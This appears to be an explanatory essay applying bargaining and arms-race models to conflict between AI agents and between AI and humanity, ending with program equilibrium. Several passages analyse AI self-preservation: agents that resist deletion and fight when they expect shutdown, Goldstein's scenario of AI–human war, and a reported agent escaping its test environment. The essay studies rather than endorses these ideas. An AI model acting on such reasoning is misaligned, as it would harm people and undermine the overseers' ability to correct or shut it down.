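Above 62.5%, an agent strikes even if it is certain that its rival will wait.

An agent that wants peace must also consider how its rival sees it. At a first-striker advantage of 60%, an agent that estimates a 10% risk of being attacked would wait. But if its rival estimates a 25% risk of being attacked, the rival will strike, and an agent that realises this should strike first. Neither side can easily reassure the other, because outsiders can rarely see what an agent's compute is doing.

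More arms can increase the temptation to strike first faster than they strengthen deterrence, as in a 2010 model by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel that Baliga and colleagues cite. Copies and backups beyond the reach of a single raid should reduce this temptation, because they let the victim keep fighting.

### When automatic responses help

An owner who uses software to respond can act as fast as the raider. The effect depends on whether the software contains the raid or retaliates.

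Containment means cancelling a key, freezing a transfer or disconnecting a machine. It reduces g even when the raider is unidentified. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected within minutes that an agent had escaped its test environment, but that no automatic containment stopped the run, which continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. At 100 an hour, the software raider in the earlier example would have emptied the owner's stores well before then.

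Retaliation is much more sensitive to mistakes than briefly disconnecting a machine. Suppose a monitoring program checks 10,000 events a day, one of which is a real attack. If it catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless events, it will raise about ten false alarms a day and one genuine one, so any given alarm has only about a 9% chance of being real. That may be enough to justify disconnecting a machine for a few minutes, but a defender that needs 75% confidence to punish should not retaliate.

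Mistaken retaliation can spread if the innocent party also responds automatically. If each strike provokes 0.8 further strikes on average, one mistake leads to about five strikes in total. At 0.95 it leads to about twenty, and at 1 or more the average total has no limit unless someone intervenes or the agents run out of resources.

People also misidentify attackers, but they retaliate more slowly. When attackers broke into American military computers in 1998, investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks seemed to originate. Baliga and colleagues recount that the attackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. A program set to retaliate within seconds would have left no time to identify them.

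One advantage of automatic retaliation is that it makes threats credible. A victim may prefer to let a raid go once it is over, and raiders who expect this will not take the threat seriously. In the model, a defender that can commit to a rule in advance faces fewer attacks from everyone. Even so, the defender may do better to punish less after ambiguous signals, because commitment deters many real attacks and a larger share of the remaining signals are false alarms.

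The model ends once the defender has retaliated, so it leaves out any counterattack. In *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an essay for a general audience, the same scholars (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky) warn that hitting back hard after every cyberattack risks punishing the wrong party and escalating into a catastrophic conflict.

Automatic retaliation is safest after a signal that only one party could have produced, such as an instruction signed with that party's secret key. Even then, the victim has to consider that the raider may have stolen the key.

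## Does fighting without casualties make conflict more likely?

If two agents fight over a rented server, nobody dies, and the owner of the losing agent may restore it from a backup the same day. Fighting that does so little harm seems likely to happen more often. The usual way to examine this comes from political science. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments ever fight, since both sides would do better to agree in advance on whatever division the war would produce and avoid the losses.

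### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two sides contest $100. Each has a 50% chance of winning all of it, and a fight costs each side $20, so fighting is worth $30 to each. Both sides therefore prefer any split between 30 and 70 to a fight. In general, if side A wins with probability p, and fighting costs the two sides cA and cB as fractions of the stake, both prefer to give A any share x for which

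p − cA < x < p + cB.

The bargaining range is the set of splits that both sides prefer to fighting, and its width is the sum of their costs of fighting. If two evenly matched sides dispute a prize worth 100 and a fight costs each side only 1, the range shrinks to the splits that give each side between 49 and 51.

Lower costs of fighting narrow the range of deals that both sides prefer to war, but do not eliminate it. Two sides that know the odds, can divide the prize finely and can trust each other to keep an agreement will settle at 50:50 whether a fight costs them 20 or 1. But when the range is narrow, a smaller mistake about the odds or a smaller doubt about the other side's good faith can prevent a deal.

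| Cost of a fight to each side | Splits that both prefer to fighting | No deal if each side puts its own chance of winning above | No stable peace if striking first, rather than second, raises the chance of winning by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 to 70 | 70% | 40 points |
| 10 | 40 to 60 | 60% | 20 points |
| 5 | 45 to 55 | 55% | 10 points |
| 1 | 49 to 51 | 51% | 2 points |

The third column follows because neither side will accept less than it expects from fighting. If each side thinks it has a 52% chance of winning and a fight costs each of them 1, each insists on at least 51, and their minimum demands add up to 102. If a fight costs each of them 20, each would accept 32.

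Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate of the odds, so if they disagree, each must know something that the other does not. Sharing it would let them find a deal, but each side has reason to bluff or to hide its strengths. In 1904 Russia's leaders believed they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and a better idea of how well its own army could fight. Japan could not have convinced Russia by announcing this, and explaining its plans would have spoiled them. An AI agent that has found a flaw in a rival's system faces the same difficulty, because the rival can repair the flaw as soon as the agent proves it exists.

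### When cheap fights become worth the risk

Suppose A makes one final demand, and B either accepts or fights. B knows whether A's chance of winning is 40% or 60%. A knows only that the two are equally likely.

If a fight costs each side 20, A can demand 60 and be sure that B will accept. Demanding 80 would bring A 80 half the time and a fight worth 20 to A the other half, an average of 50, so A makes the safe demand. If a fight costs each side 1, the safe demand is only 41. Demanding 61 would bring A 61 half the time and a fight worth 39 the other half, which again averages 50, so A takes the gamble and a fight breaks out half the time. A prefers the gamble whenever a fight costs each side less than 10.

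These fights do little damage. If each side uses up 1 in a fight, the gamble destroys an average of 1 out of 100, because half of the encounters end in a fight. Fighting can therefore become more frequent while total losses from it stay small, although both sides still bear the burden of arming.

Lower costs of fighting don't change the risk of war if uncertainty about those costs shrinks in proportion. Suppose two sides are dividing a prize worth 100 and both know the odds in a war are even, but A knows only that B's cost of fighting is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40. If A's own cost is 20, its best demand is 60, and B fights 25% of the time. If all these costs fall to a twentieth, so that A's cost is 1 and B's is between 0 and 2, A demands 50.5 and the risk is still 25%. But if only A's cost falls to 1, A demands 69.5 and the risk rises to about 49%. Fearon proves more generally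 that some risk of war remains if A is unsure of B's cost and A's own cost is small enough.

None of this makes a particular fight predictable. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining an individual war to explaining why a coin came up heads.

A large enough first-strike advantage rules out peace, as in the earlier example of two equally armed agents, and the advantage needed is smaller when fighting costs less. In Fearon's model, peace is ruled out when the gap between a side's chance of winning if it strikes first and its chance if it is struck first exceeds cA + cB, the two sides' combined costs. If fighting costs each side 1, the limit is 2, so an agent that wins 52% of the fights it starts and 48% of those it doesn't is past it. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars between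 states on their own, and points out that leaders did not reason this way even in July 1914. He thinks it more plausible that these advantages narrow the range of possible settlements, which makes other bargaining problems harder to solve. Agents with very low costs could more easily reach the point where no peaceful settlement is possible.

A prize that is hard to divide causes similar trouble. Suppose A has a 60% chance of winning a prize worth 100 that can be divided only into quarters. If fighting would cost each side 20, both would prefer a settlement that gave A either 50 or 75. If it would cost each side only 1, A's share would have to be between 59 and 61, and no division into quarters allows that. Agents can divide computing time by the second, but a single administrator account is harder to split. They could take turns or pay compensation, and Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who used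 lotteries to share out construction contracts.

### What agents can still lose

A fight without deaths still causes losses, and a backup restores only some of what an agent or its principal can lose.

| What a fight can cost | What remains lost after restoring a backup |
|---|---|
| Compute | The processing time spent on fighting, and any machines the winner keeps |
| Data | Work done since the last backup, and the secrecy of anything the rival copied |
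| Access | Accounts that a provider has closed, and keys that need replacing |
| Reputation | The trust of customers who know the account or the principal |
| Time | Missed deadlines and lost earnings |
| The principal's money | Payments that no one can reverse, fines and compensation |
| A copy's continued operation | That particular run, even if another copy takes over the work |

These losses can be large enough to keep the peace, because costs count relative to the stake. Suppose an agent disputes a $1,000 contract, and a fight would use $80 of compute, interrupt $40 of paid work and lose $80 of future business. The total is $200, or 20% of the stake, as in Fearon's example. If the agent uses a throwaway account, the $80 reputational loss disappears and the cost falls to 12%. On a $100,000 contract, the same $200 loss is 0.2% of the stake, and two such agents could settle only between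 49.8% and 50.2% of the contract's value.

Only losses that peace would avoid widen the bargaining range. A government pays its soldiers in peace as well as war, so their wages do not widen it. If an agent moves compute from paid work to attack only when a fight begins, settling would let it keep that compute in paid work. Agents that arm at the last minute may therefore have more to gain from a deal than the absence of casualties suggests.

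### Copies that accept deletion and agents that do not

The last row of the table matters only if the agent cares about it. If copies are willing to be deleted, as the members of Shulman's superorganisms are, the only losses when a run ends are its compute and work.

Suppose an agent does care about being deleted. It has even odds of winning a fight, its material cost of fighting is 1, and its rival's cost is also 1. Only the loser is deleted. If the agent values its continued operation at 38, its expected loss from fighting is 1 plus half of 38, or 20. It would accept any share above 30 rather than fight, and the rival would let it have up to 51. Caring about survival makes the agent easier to deter, but it also lets the rival extract concessions that a copy indifferent to deletion would refuse.

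The same preference leads to war if the agent also expects to be deleted in peacetime. Fighting now gives it a 50% chance of survival, so fighting is worth 50 − 1 + 19 = 68 to the agent. It would need at least 68 to accept a deal that ends in its deletion, and the rival will offer no more than 51. Only a deal that lets the agent keep running would restore the range of 30 to 51. How much an agent has to lose by fighting therefore depends on its prospects in both peace and war, and on whether it regards a restored backup as its own survival or as a replacement.

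### When someone else bears the losses

Casualties may also disappear on only one side. If an agent and a human are equally likely to win a prize of 100, but in a fight the agent would lose 1 and the human 20, both prefer any settlement that gives the agent between 49 and 70 to fighting. If they split the difference, the agent gets 59.5 despite being no stronger. The side with less to lose can get part of its income from the other's fear of fighting, which is a form of predation.

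Decision-makers may also ignore losses that fall on other people. Fearon sets this explanation of war aside to concentrate on governments that count all losses, but he considers it very important in practice. Suppose a country has an even chance of winning a war over a prize worth 100. The war would inflict losses of 20 on the country, but its leader counts only 1 of that. The leader would reject any share below 49, although the country would be better off accepting 31 than fighting.

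Remote weapons such as armed drones are the closest human precedent, because the operator can strike without physical risk. By lowering a country's losses, they could weaken public opposition to a strike and so make force easier to use. A survey experiment can isolate the effect on opinion by describing the same strike to two random groups, with soldiers at risk in one version and only drones in the other, and comparing support. The results would not settle whether governments strike more often, because governments also weigh retaliation, their allies and the value of the target. Records of actual strikes reflect government decisions, but governments tend to send drones to places where they already have enemies, so many of those strikes might have happened without drones.

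Agents have no voters, so the part of this effect that depends on public opinion does not apply to them. The nearest equivalent to a voter is the principal, who pays the agent's bills and may face a lawsuit. A principal who would object to a costly fight can restrain an agent only if the agent gives weight to the principal's losses or if someone monitors it. Without a public, agents also lose one way of making threats believable. Fearon notes that leaders can commit themselves by making public promises, because backing down would embarrass them at home. An anonymous agent does not risk this embarrassment, so its rival has more reason to suspect a bluff and is more likely to misjudge when the agent will fight.

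### Goldstein on war between AI and humanity

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the bargaining range to conflict between people and AI systems of roughly human ability. He assumes that these systems reason strategically and have goals that conflict with ours. These assumptions are not enough for war, because both sides would still gain from a deal. But he argues that the usual obstacles to a deal would be especially large.

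One obstacle to bargaining is disagreement about who would win. Scores on tests of AI ability cannot be converted into a chance of victory, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AI to learn from. The two sides may also draw different conclusions from the same data. Goldstein expects some people to be so sure that AI will remain an obedient tool that they put their chance of winning at 100% and see no reason to bargain.

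Rapid shifts in power are another obstacle to bargaining, and Powell (2006) also attributes bargaining failures to large, rapid shifts. Suppose humans would win a war with 70% probability this year but only 30% next year. Resources worth 100 are at stake each year, and the winner of a war now would take both years' resources. Fighting now is worth 140 to the humans, minus the cost of the war. If the AI systems concede everything this year and the two sides divide next year's resources according to the new odds, peace is worth 130. Humans therefore do better to fight now if a war costs them less than 10. The AI systems would gain by promising to remain generous, but nothing would make them keep that promise once they are stronger. Goldstein adds that some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI system that agrees to an off-switch, for example, becomes less able to resist further demands.

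Goldstein's third concern is how far a war would escalate. Each side might spare the other's cities if it expected the same in return. In his numerical example, mutual restraint is worth 0.4 to each side and total war 0.1. A side that fights without limits against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the restrained opponent gets nothing. So a side benefits from restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to show restraint too. Human armies base these expectations on shared landmarks, like borders or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no civilians, and their data centres may stand inside human cities. When only one side has casualties, the two sides therefore lose a basis for mutual restraint, and the war could be extremely deadly for people.

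Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and expanding trade so that both sides have more to lose. He also raises the possibility of giving AI systems their own territory. Trade and territory would work partly by restoring the potential losses that make peace attractive.

### Objections to Goldstein's analysis

One commenter on the forum post *Will AI and Humanity Go to War*, which reproduces the paper's introduction, objected that an AI disaster might resemble a hurricane more than a rival state. In that case there would be nobody to negotiate with. The objection does not apply to the strategic systems that Goldstein defines, but it is a reason to doubt that those are the systems to worry about.

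Goldstein excludes AI systems far stronger than humans, because the costs of fighting fall as the gap in power grows. If an AI system has a 99% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and fighting costs it 0.5, it will accept nothing below 98.5. A peaceful deal is still possible, but it leaves humans with almost nothing unless the AI system cares about them for other reasons. The essay *AGI & War* identifies another cost of fighting that could disappear. People now account for most of the value of production, so killing them destroys much of what a conqueror could gain. If machines replaced their work, a conqueror would lose much less by killing them.

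Svarc's *Defending Alignment* disputes that conflicting goals are so dangerous, because states have them without inevitably destroying each other, and wanting some power does not imply wanting it whatever the consequences. Svarc is criticising a different paper, by Goldstein and two colleagues, but the point bears on Goldstein's starting assumption here. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept the general point in their reply, but argue that states keep the peace partly by threatening each other with damage, which requires comparable power. They add that AI systems may face hostile conditions, in which they are constantly destroyed and replaced by better models, and that a desire for self-preservation would then be more likely to end in catastrophe. In terms of the earlier example, such systems would be deleted even if they chose peace.

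## Do patient agents keep the peace?

The effects of a fight can last for many periods, so the choice between fighting and settling depends partly on the discount factor, δ. If an agent receives 1 in every period, all the periods after today are together worth

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ)

to it now. At δ = 0.5 the whole future is worth as much as today alone, at 0.8 four times as much, and at 0.9 nine times as much.

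In models of arming, patience makes agents behave better under some conditions and worse under others. Economists usually expect patient agents to behave better, because they have more to lose by making an enemy.

### Restraint through the threat of punishment

In the basic model, with R = 100 and m = 1, two unarmed agents consume 100 each. If only one of them arms, it takes 199. Agents that meet only once both arm fully and get 50 each.

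Agents that meet in every period can follow a different rule: stay unarmed as long as the other does, and arm with 50 for ever after a breach. A cheat then gains 99 today and loses 50 in every later period, so restraint pays if

50 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 99,

which requires δ to be at least 0.66. At δ = 0.7, restraint is worth 333 and cheating 316. At δ = 0.6, restraint is worth 250 and cheating 274.

Less patient agents can still keep a looser truce, in which each holds a limited amount of arms, because an agent gains less by cheating against an armed rival than against an unarmed one.

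| Arms each agent may hold | Each consumes under the truce | Most a cheat can get in one period | Lowest δ at which the truce holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 199 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 98 | 162 | 0.57 |
| 8 | 92 | 128 | 0.46 |
| 18 | 82 | 98 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 68 | 72 | 0.18 |

A "period" in this calculation is the time the victim needs to notice a breach and rearm. An agent that gives next year half the weight of this year has a δ of 0.5 per year, which is too low for full disarmament. If its rival can respond within a month, the relevant δ is about 0.94. Fast monitoring can therefore make up for impatience, unless the cheat can take a large stock, such as a cryptocurrency balance, before the victim reacts.

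Folk theorems, a set of general results in game theory, show that players who are patient enough can sustain many cooperative outcomes, but they don't guarantee that the players will reach one. Permanent arming is also an equilibrium, and so are stranger patterns. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) gives the example of two states that disarm in odd periods and fight in even ones.

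The threat of permanent punishment is also hard to believe, because after a breach both agents would gain by forgiving it and starting again. An agent that expects to be forgiven has less reason not to cheat.

### When patience leads to arming and war

In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) modelled conflict over time and found that waste can increase as agents give more weight to the future. Waste also increases with potential growth, initial resources and the effectiveness of conflict. Their model did not distinguish armed settlement from open fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) made that distinction in a model with a fixed end, and McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, made it in a model without one.

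These later models assume that two sides can agree each period on how to divide the output, but cannot make a lasting agreement about arms. A settlement leaves both sides armed, so they put resources into arms again in the next period. A victory that removes the rival lets the winner stop arming.

Suppose the prize is 1 per period and the two sides are equally strong. Under armed settlement each gets half the prize and spends a on arms in every period. A war destroys a share d of today's prize, and the winner then takes the whole prize in every later period without arming. The two options are worth

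settling: (1/2 − a) / (1 − δ)

fighting: (1 − d)/2 − a + (1/2) × δ/(1 − δ).

Both options use up a today, so today's arming cancels out. Fighting loses each side d/2 on average today and saves it a in every later period. It pays if

δ/(1 − δ) > d/(2a).

| Arming per side (a) | Fighting pays above this δ if d = 0.5 | Fighting pays above this δ if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
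| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.17 |

With a = 0.1, d = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, settling is worth 2.00 to each side and fighting 2.15. No other division of the prize would prevent a fight, because the two sides together would need at least 4.30 to give up fighting and an armed peace provides only 4.00. In Fearon's one-period example there was always some division that both sides preferred to a fight, but here staying armed takes up so many resources that no such division exists.

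Software could move the threshold either way. If fights destroy little, the threshold falls, and even moderately patient agents would fight. But agents that can switch compute to attack at the last minute spend little on arms in peacetime, which lowers *a* and raises the threshold.

The example fixes the amount of arming in advance. In a later paper, McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, let the two sides choose it. With a prize of 1, each side's arming is

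(m/4) × (1 − d + δ/(1 − δ)).

Patience enters this formula because the sides are arming over all future prizes as well as today's. With d at 0.5, increasing δ from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles arming. At m = 1, the δ above which fighting is worthwhile falls to 0.44 if d is 0.5, and to 0.16 if d is 0.1. At high values of δ, the formula gives a level of arming that costs more than one period's prize, so agents without savings or credit could not arm this much. Rebel groups have dealt with the same problem by selling the rights to minerals they did not yet control, according to research that McBride and Skaperdas cited in 2005.

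Longer wars make peace more attractive. If the war in the example lasts three periods and destroys the same share of the prize in each, fighting is the better choice only when δ is above 0.89 for d = 0.5, or above 0.69 for d = 0.1. In their 2005 paper, McBride and Skaperdas also analyze a version in which a side must win several battles to eliminate its rival, and each win improves its odds in the next battle. Armed peace becomes more likely there but is not guaranteed, since total victory remains the only way to stop paying for arms.

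Patience can also lead an owner to fight to keep its property. In 2009 McBride and Skaperdas modelled a long-lived party that faces a new claimant in every period, who can sue it for a payment. It can buy each claimant off, or go to court hoping that a win will discourage the others. Suppose each claim is for 100, a trial costs each side 10, and lawyers cost the long-lived party another 5 whenever someone sues. It wins its first case with probability 0.6. If it wins, nobody sues again; if it loses, its chance of winning falls to 0.4 and it settles with everyone who follows. With these numbers it does better to go to court if δ is above about 0.61. For the same reason, a long-lived agent that faces a stream of disposable extortionists might refuse to pay the first one.

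### How far arms can fall

Patience might still lead the two sides to limit their arms and so remove the reason for war. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that decide in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. The states can use arms to deter attacks and take territory, but arms also influence how they resolve other disputes. If the states cooperate on those disputes, they have less reason to compete in arms.

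Even so, an arms limit can be too low to be safe. When both sides hold fewer arms, either side needs fewer extra arms to overwhelm the other by surprise, and a side that has been eliminated cannot punish the attacker.

The running example shows roughly how large this problem is. Suppose both sides promise to hold only G arms each and to split the prize of 1 equally, with d = 0.5. One side can secretly build more arms and attack. Its chance of winning follows the ratio form with m = 1, and if it wins, it keeps the prize permanently.

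| δ | Lowest arms limit that deters a surprise attack (each side, as % of the prize) |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 0.5 | 16.7 |
| Above 0.5 | No limit works |

In the repeated basic model, more patient agents could keep lower limits. In this model they need higher limits, and no limit is enough once δ exceeds 0.5. If a fight destroys only a tenth of the prize, that threshold is about 0.17. The problem would not arise if software could make the limits impossible for either side to break.

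### Experiments with people

Both results are hard to test on historical conflicts because nobody can observe how much leaders value the future. The First World War has been used as evidence for each. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, cites the political scientist Robert Axelrod's argument that trench units that faced each other for long periods came to cooperate. McBride and Skaperdas point out that the war as a whole continued after the stalemate was obvious, and suggest that each side still hoped for lasting dominance.

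In the laboratory, a researcher can set how much future rounds matter to players by choosing the chance that a game continues. McBride and Skaperdas did this with 72 students at UCLA. In each match, two students had 100 points per round to divide. If both chose "split", each got 50 points per round and paid a fee of 30, which represented arming, leaving 20. If either chose "flip", a coin toss decided who got all 100 points in every round. Both students then paid the fee in the first round only, and the winner paid another 30 for damage. The winner therefore earned 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and got nothing after that.

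In the running example, a and d are both 0.3, so flipping should be worthwhile once the chance of continuing exceeds one third.

| Chance that the match continues | Expected points if both split | Expected points if anyone flips | Share of choices that were "flip" | Matches in which both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

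The students flipped far more often when the future mattered, as the model predicts, and 39 of the 72 individually followed the predicted pattern. The difference in flipping between 0.5 and 0.75 was not statistically significant, although flipping was much more profitable at 0.75. More than a quarter of the choices in one-round matches were also flips, even though flipping in those matches cut each student's expected points from 20 to 5.

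The experiment leaves out the usual reason to expect patience to keep the peace. Each student made one choice per match, and the arming fee was fixed, so nobody could offer to disarm or punish a cheat later. The experiment therefore tests whether people see the value of a permanent victory, but not which effect of patience would be stronger if both were possible.

Tingley tested a different reason for patient people to fight, using a model from Fearon's 1995 article. Player A offers player B a share of a prize of 1. If B rejects the offer, each pays 0.2 and the winner of a lottery gets the prize in every remaining period. A's chance of winning is 30% in the first period and 70% from then on, so B's position gets worse after the first period.

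If the chance of continuing is 0.7, a fight in the first period is worth 2.13 to B. Peace would be worth only 1.56 to B even if A gave it the entire prize that period, because A would offer much less once A's odds of winning improved, so B should reject every offer. If the chance of continuing is 0.3, the same fight is worth only 0.80, and B should accept an offer of 0.73 or more.

Thirty-six students played each version, and each group went through the experiment twice. The first time, they rejected about the same share of first-period offers at both settings. The second time, they rejected 63% at the higher chance of continuing and 51% at the lower one, a difference that is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08). Among offers of 0.7 or more, the difference was larger, at 61% against 35%.

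The direction agrees with the model, but the 51% does not, because the model predicts that in that version A makes acceptable offers and B takes them. A's average offer was only 0.63, which partly explains the gap. The students moved closer to the predictions with practice, so agents with more experience of such games might match the predictions more closely.

An agent that expects its rival to receive a better model next month is in B's position, and the more it cares about later months, the more reason it has to fight now.

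### How patient would an AI agent be?

A program doesn't age, so it might seem to have a δ close to 1. But an agent can care a great deal about next week and still have little reason to plan for it, because it may not be running then. If it gives next week 99% of the weight of this week and has a 90% chance of still being in use, its effective δ is

0.99 × 0.90 = 0.89.

The agent's discount factor is multiplied by its chance of still being there next week, because a reward counts only if the agent is there to receive it, and then counts at 99% of its value. Over two weeks both factors apply twice. A small risk of replacement lowers δ from 0.99 to 0.89, which cuts the value of future rewards from 99 times this week's reward to about 8 times. Because a lower chance of continuing has the same effect as less patience, McBride and Skaperdas use the chance of another round to represent patience.

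The effective δ is also multiplied by the prize's growth or decline each week. If the prize grows by 5% a week, the effective δ in this example rises to 0.94 and the future is worth about 15 times as much as this week. If the prize is a stock of chips that loses 5% of its value each week, δ falls to 0.85 and the future is worth between five and six times as much as this week. Rapid growth in AI could have both effects at once, since it makes computing more valuable while new chips make the old ones obsolete.

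If an agent is created for one task and cares only about its own run, its δ is zero once the task is over. Later punishment cannot deter it, and it has no reason to fight for lasting supremacy, so it takes whatever helps it now. A known end date can undermine restraint in a similar way, because no one can be punished for what they do in the last period.

Many agents may care about more than their own run. If an agent serves its principal's interests, being replaced matters little, because a successor can carry on the work. The relevant δ is then the principal's. A company that discounts future income at 10% a year has an annual δ of 0.91, while a start-up with six months of money left, or a criminal who expects to be arrested, may have a much lower one. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack ended their own runs to pass information to others, which suggests that they may have valued other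 agents' later success.

McBride and Skaperdas suggest that people who identify closely with the future of their ethnic group, or with religious salvation, tend to value the future highly and so make conflicts harder to settle. Copies with the loyalty that Shulman expected of superorganisms would have a similar outlook.

Agents with different levels of patience may settle where two patient ones would fight. In the running example with a = 0.1 and d = 0.5, an agent with δ = 0.8 accepts peace if it gets at least 53% of the prize, and one with δ = 0.5 accepts if it gets at least 42.5%. These shares add up to less than the whole prize, so a deal is possible, but the patient agent gets more than half even though the two are equally strong.

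One way to estimate a language model's own patience is to offer it choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. A model that is indifferent between $100 today and $125 in a year has a yearly δ of 0.8. A model's patience may also depend on how far off both rewards are. It might prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Such an agent could sincerely plan to respect a truce next month and then break it when the day came.

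Such answers would be weak evidence of how an agent would act. The model does not receive the money, and its answers may repeat patterns in human writing about money. It may also be answering for an imagined person with bills to pay, in which case describing its principal differently could change δ. Its choice may reflect doubt that the later payment will arrive as well as impatience. A better test would give an agent a budget to spend now or invest for later tasks, then vary the chance that a newer agent would replace it before those tasks arrived.

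### Does a win last?

Patience supports peace when a beaten rival can still punish the winner later, and it encourages war when a win removes the rival for good. Caro-Burnett and colleagues combine both cases in one model, in a working paper revised in 2025 and not peer reviewed. Two states arm, then settle or fight. After a fight, the winner sometimes gets the chance to eliminate the loser at an extra cost. The model assumes that diplomacy never fails, so the states never get stuck in an equilibrium when both would prefer another.

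If states cannot be eliminated, sufficiently patient ones can stay disarmed. If elimination is permanent, patience makes disarmed peace harder to sustain, and as δ approaches 1, extremely heavy arming and open conflict become unavoidable. If elimination is temporary, states can cycle through peace, conflict and recovery. Moderately patient states can cooperate if the cost of elimination is high enough, particularly when elimination is temporary.

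Caro-Burnett and colleagues also let the value of the prize change from period to period. When it is high, cheating is more tempting, and the states may need to arm for a time to keep the peace. If chips suddenly became scarce, agents that had disarmed might likewise need to arm again for a time.

The running example, with a = 0.1, shows how long a win must last for fighting to be worthwhile. Suppose the loser recovers after a number of periods in which the winner takes the whole prize and need not arm. If a war destroys half of one period's prize, each side loses 0.25 on average. Two periods without arms save at most 0.2, so fighting is never worthwhile, however patient the agents are. With three such periods, it is worthwhile only if δ is above 0.91. If a war destroys only a tenth of the prize, each side loses 0.05 on average, and one period without arms is enough to make fighting worthwhile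 if δ is above 0.5. Agents that can restore themselves after fights that destroy little might therefore fight often without eliminating anybody.

Deleting a running agent or hijacking a processor is only a temporary win if the agent's principal has a backup. To permanently remove a software rival, an attacker would have to destroy every copy or take away what the copies need to run, such as the principal's money or physical control of the chips. An agent that holds its whole budget in one cryptocurrency account could lose it all in a single theft. A large company with many accounts and several data centres is much harder to eliminate.

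Even a permanent victory over one rival may save little, because other agents remain and new ones are easy to create. If the winner in the example has to keep spending 0.1 per period to guard against them, fighting saves each side only 0.05 per period on average. With d at 0.5, the δ above which fighting is worthwhile then rises from 0.71 to 0.83. If guarding the whole prize takes 0.2 per period, fighting saves nothing and is not worthwhile at any level of patience.

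## Could agreements written in code limit arming?

The truces in the repeated model relied on the threat of arming later, because conflict models usually assume that nobody can enforce an agreement about arms. If agents could write the agreement into code that neither side could break, they would not need to be patient.

In the basic model, with R = 100 and m = 1, each agent puts 50 into arms and consumes 50. If both put in only 20, the pot would be 160 and each would consume 80, so enforcement is worth up to 30 to each of them. Without enforcement, an agent whose rival puts in 20 does best by putting in about 43. It then consumes 93.5 and its rival 43. Each agent can see that the other would gain by cheating, so both go back to 50.

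An agent cannot solve this by binding only itself. If it locks its own arms at 20, its rival still does best with 43. The agent has to bind itself to hold 20 only if its rival does too. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A commitment to cooperate solves that game only if it is conditional on the other player cooperating.

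### Programs that read each other

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a way to make such a commitment, which he called program equilibrium. Applied to arming, it works as follows:

1. Each side submits a program instead of choosing a level of arms.
2. Each program receives the text of the other program.
3. Both programs run, and each outputs the amount of arms that its side will hold.

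Suppose both sides submit the program "if the other program is identical to this one, arm with 20; otherwise arm with 50". Both then arm with 20 and consume 80. If one side submits anything else, its rival arms with 50, and the most the cheater can consume is 50. Cheating therefore lowers the cheater's consumption by 30, whereas without the programs it would raise it by 13.5. Neither side can do better by changing its program while the other's stays the same, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This works even if the agents meet only once, and the threat is credible because the program carries it out automatically.

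But many other pairs of programs are also in equilibrium, including two programs that always arm with 50. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate Tennenholtz's general result that programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as the others could hold it down to. In the basic model, a rival that puts all 100 units into arms can hold an agent's payoff down to about 17. Programs that threaten to do so could therefore enforce a deal in which agent 1 arms with 40 and agent 2 with 10. Agent 1 would get 120 and agent 2 only 30, less than it gets under anarchy.

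### When the programs are not identical

A test for identical text fails if one side adds a space or writes in another programming language. Two communities that each wrote their own version of the peaceful program would arm with 50 against each other, although both versions would have kept the agreement.

One fix is to have each program check what the other does instead of how it is written. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies a program that defects unless it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. For arming, the program would search all proofs up to k characters long, hold 20 if it found a proof that the other program will hold 20, and otherwise hold 50. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the program will never hold 20 unless the other does too.

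Two such programs both hold 20, even though each waits for a proof about the other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb: if a proof system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both programs hold 20". If a proof of X exists, each program will find it and hold 20, which makes X true. The proof system can verify this from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X, and both programs find the proof and hold 20.

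The original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for programs with limited time and memory and showed that the two programs cooperate once k is large enough. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, lists how large k must be among the field's open problems.

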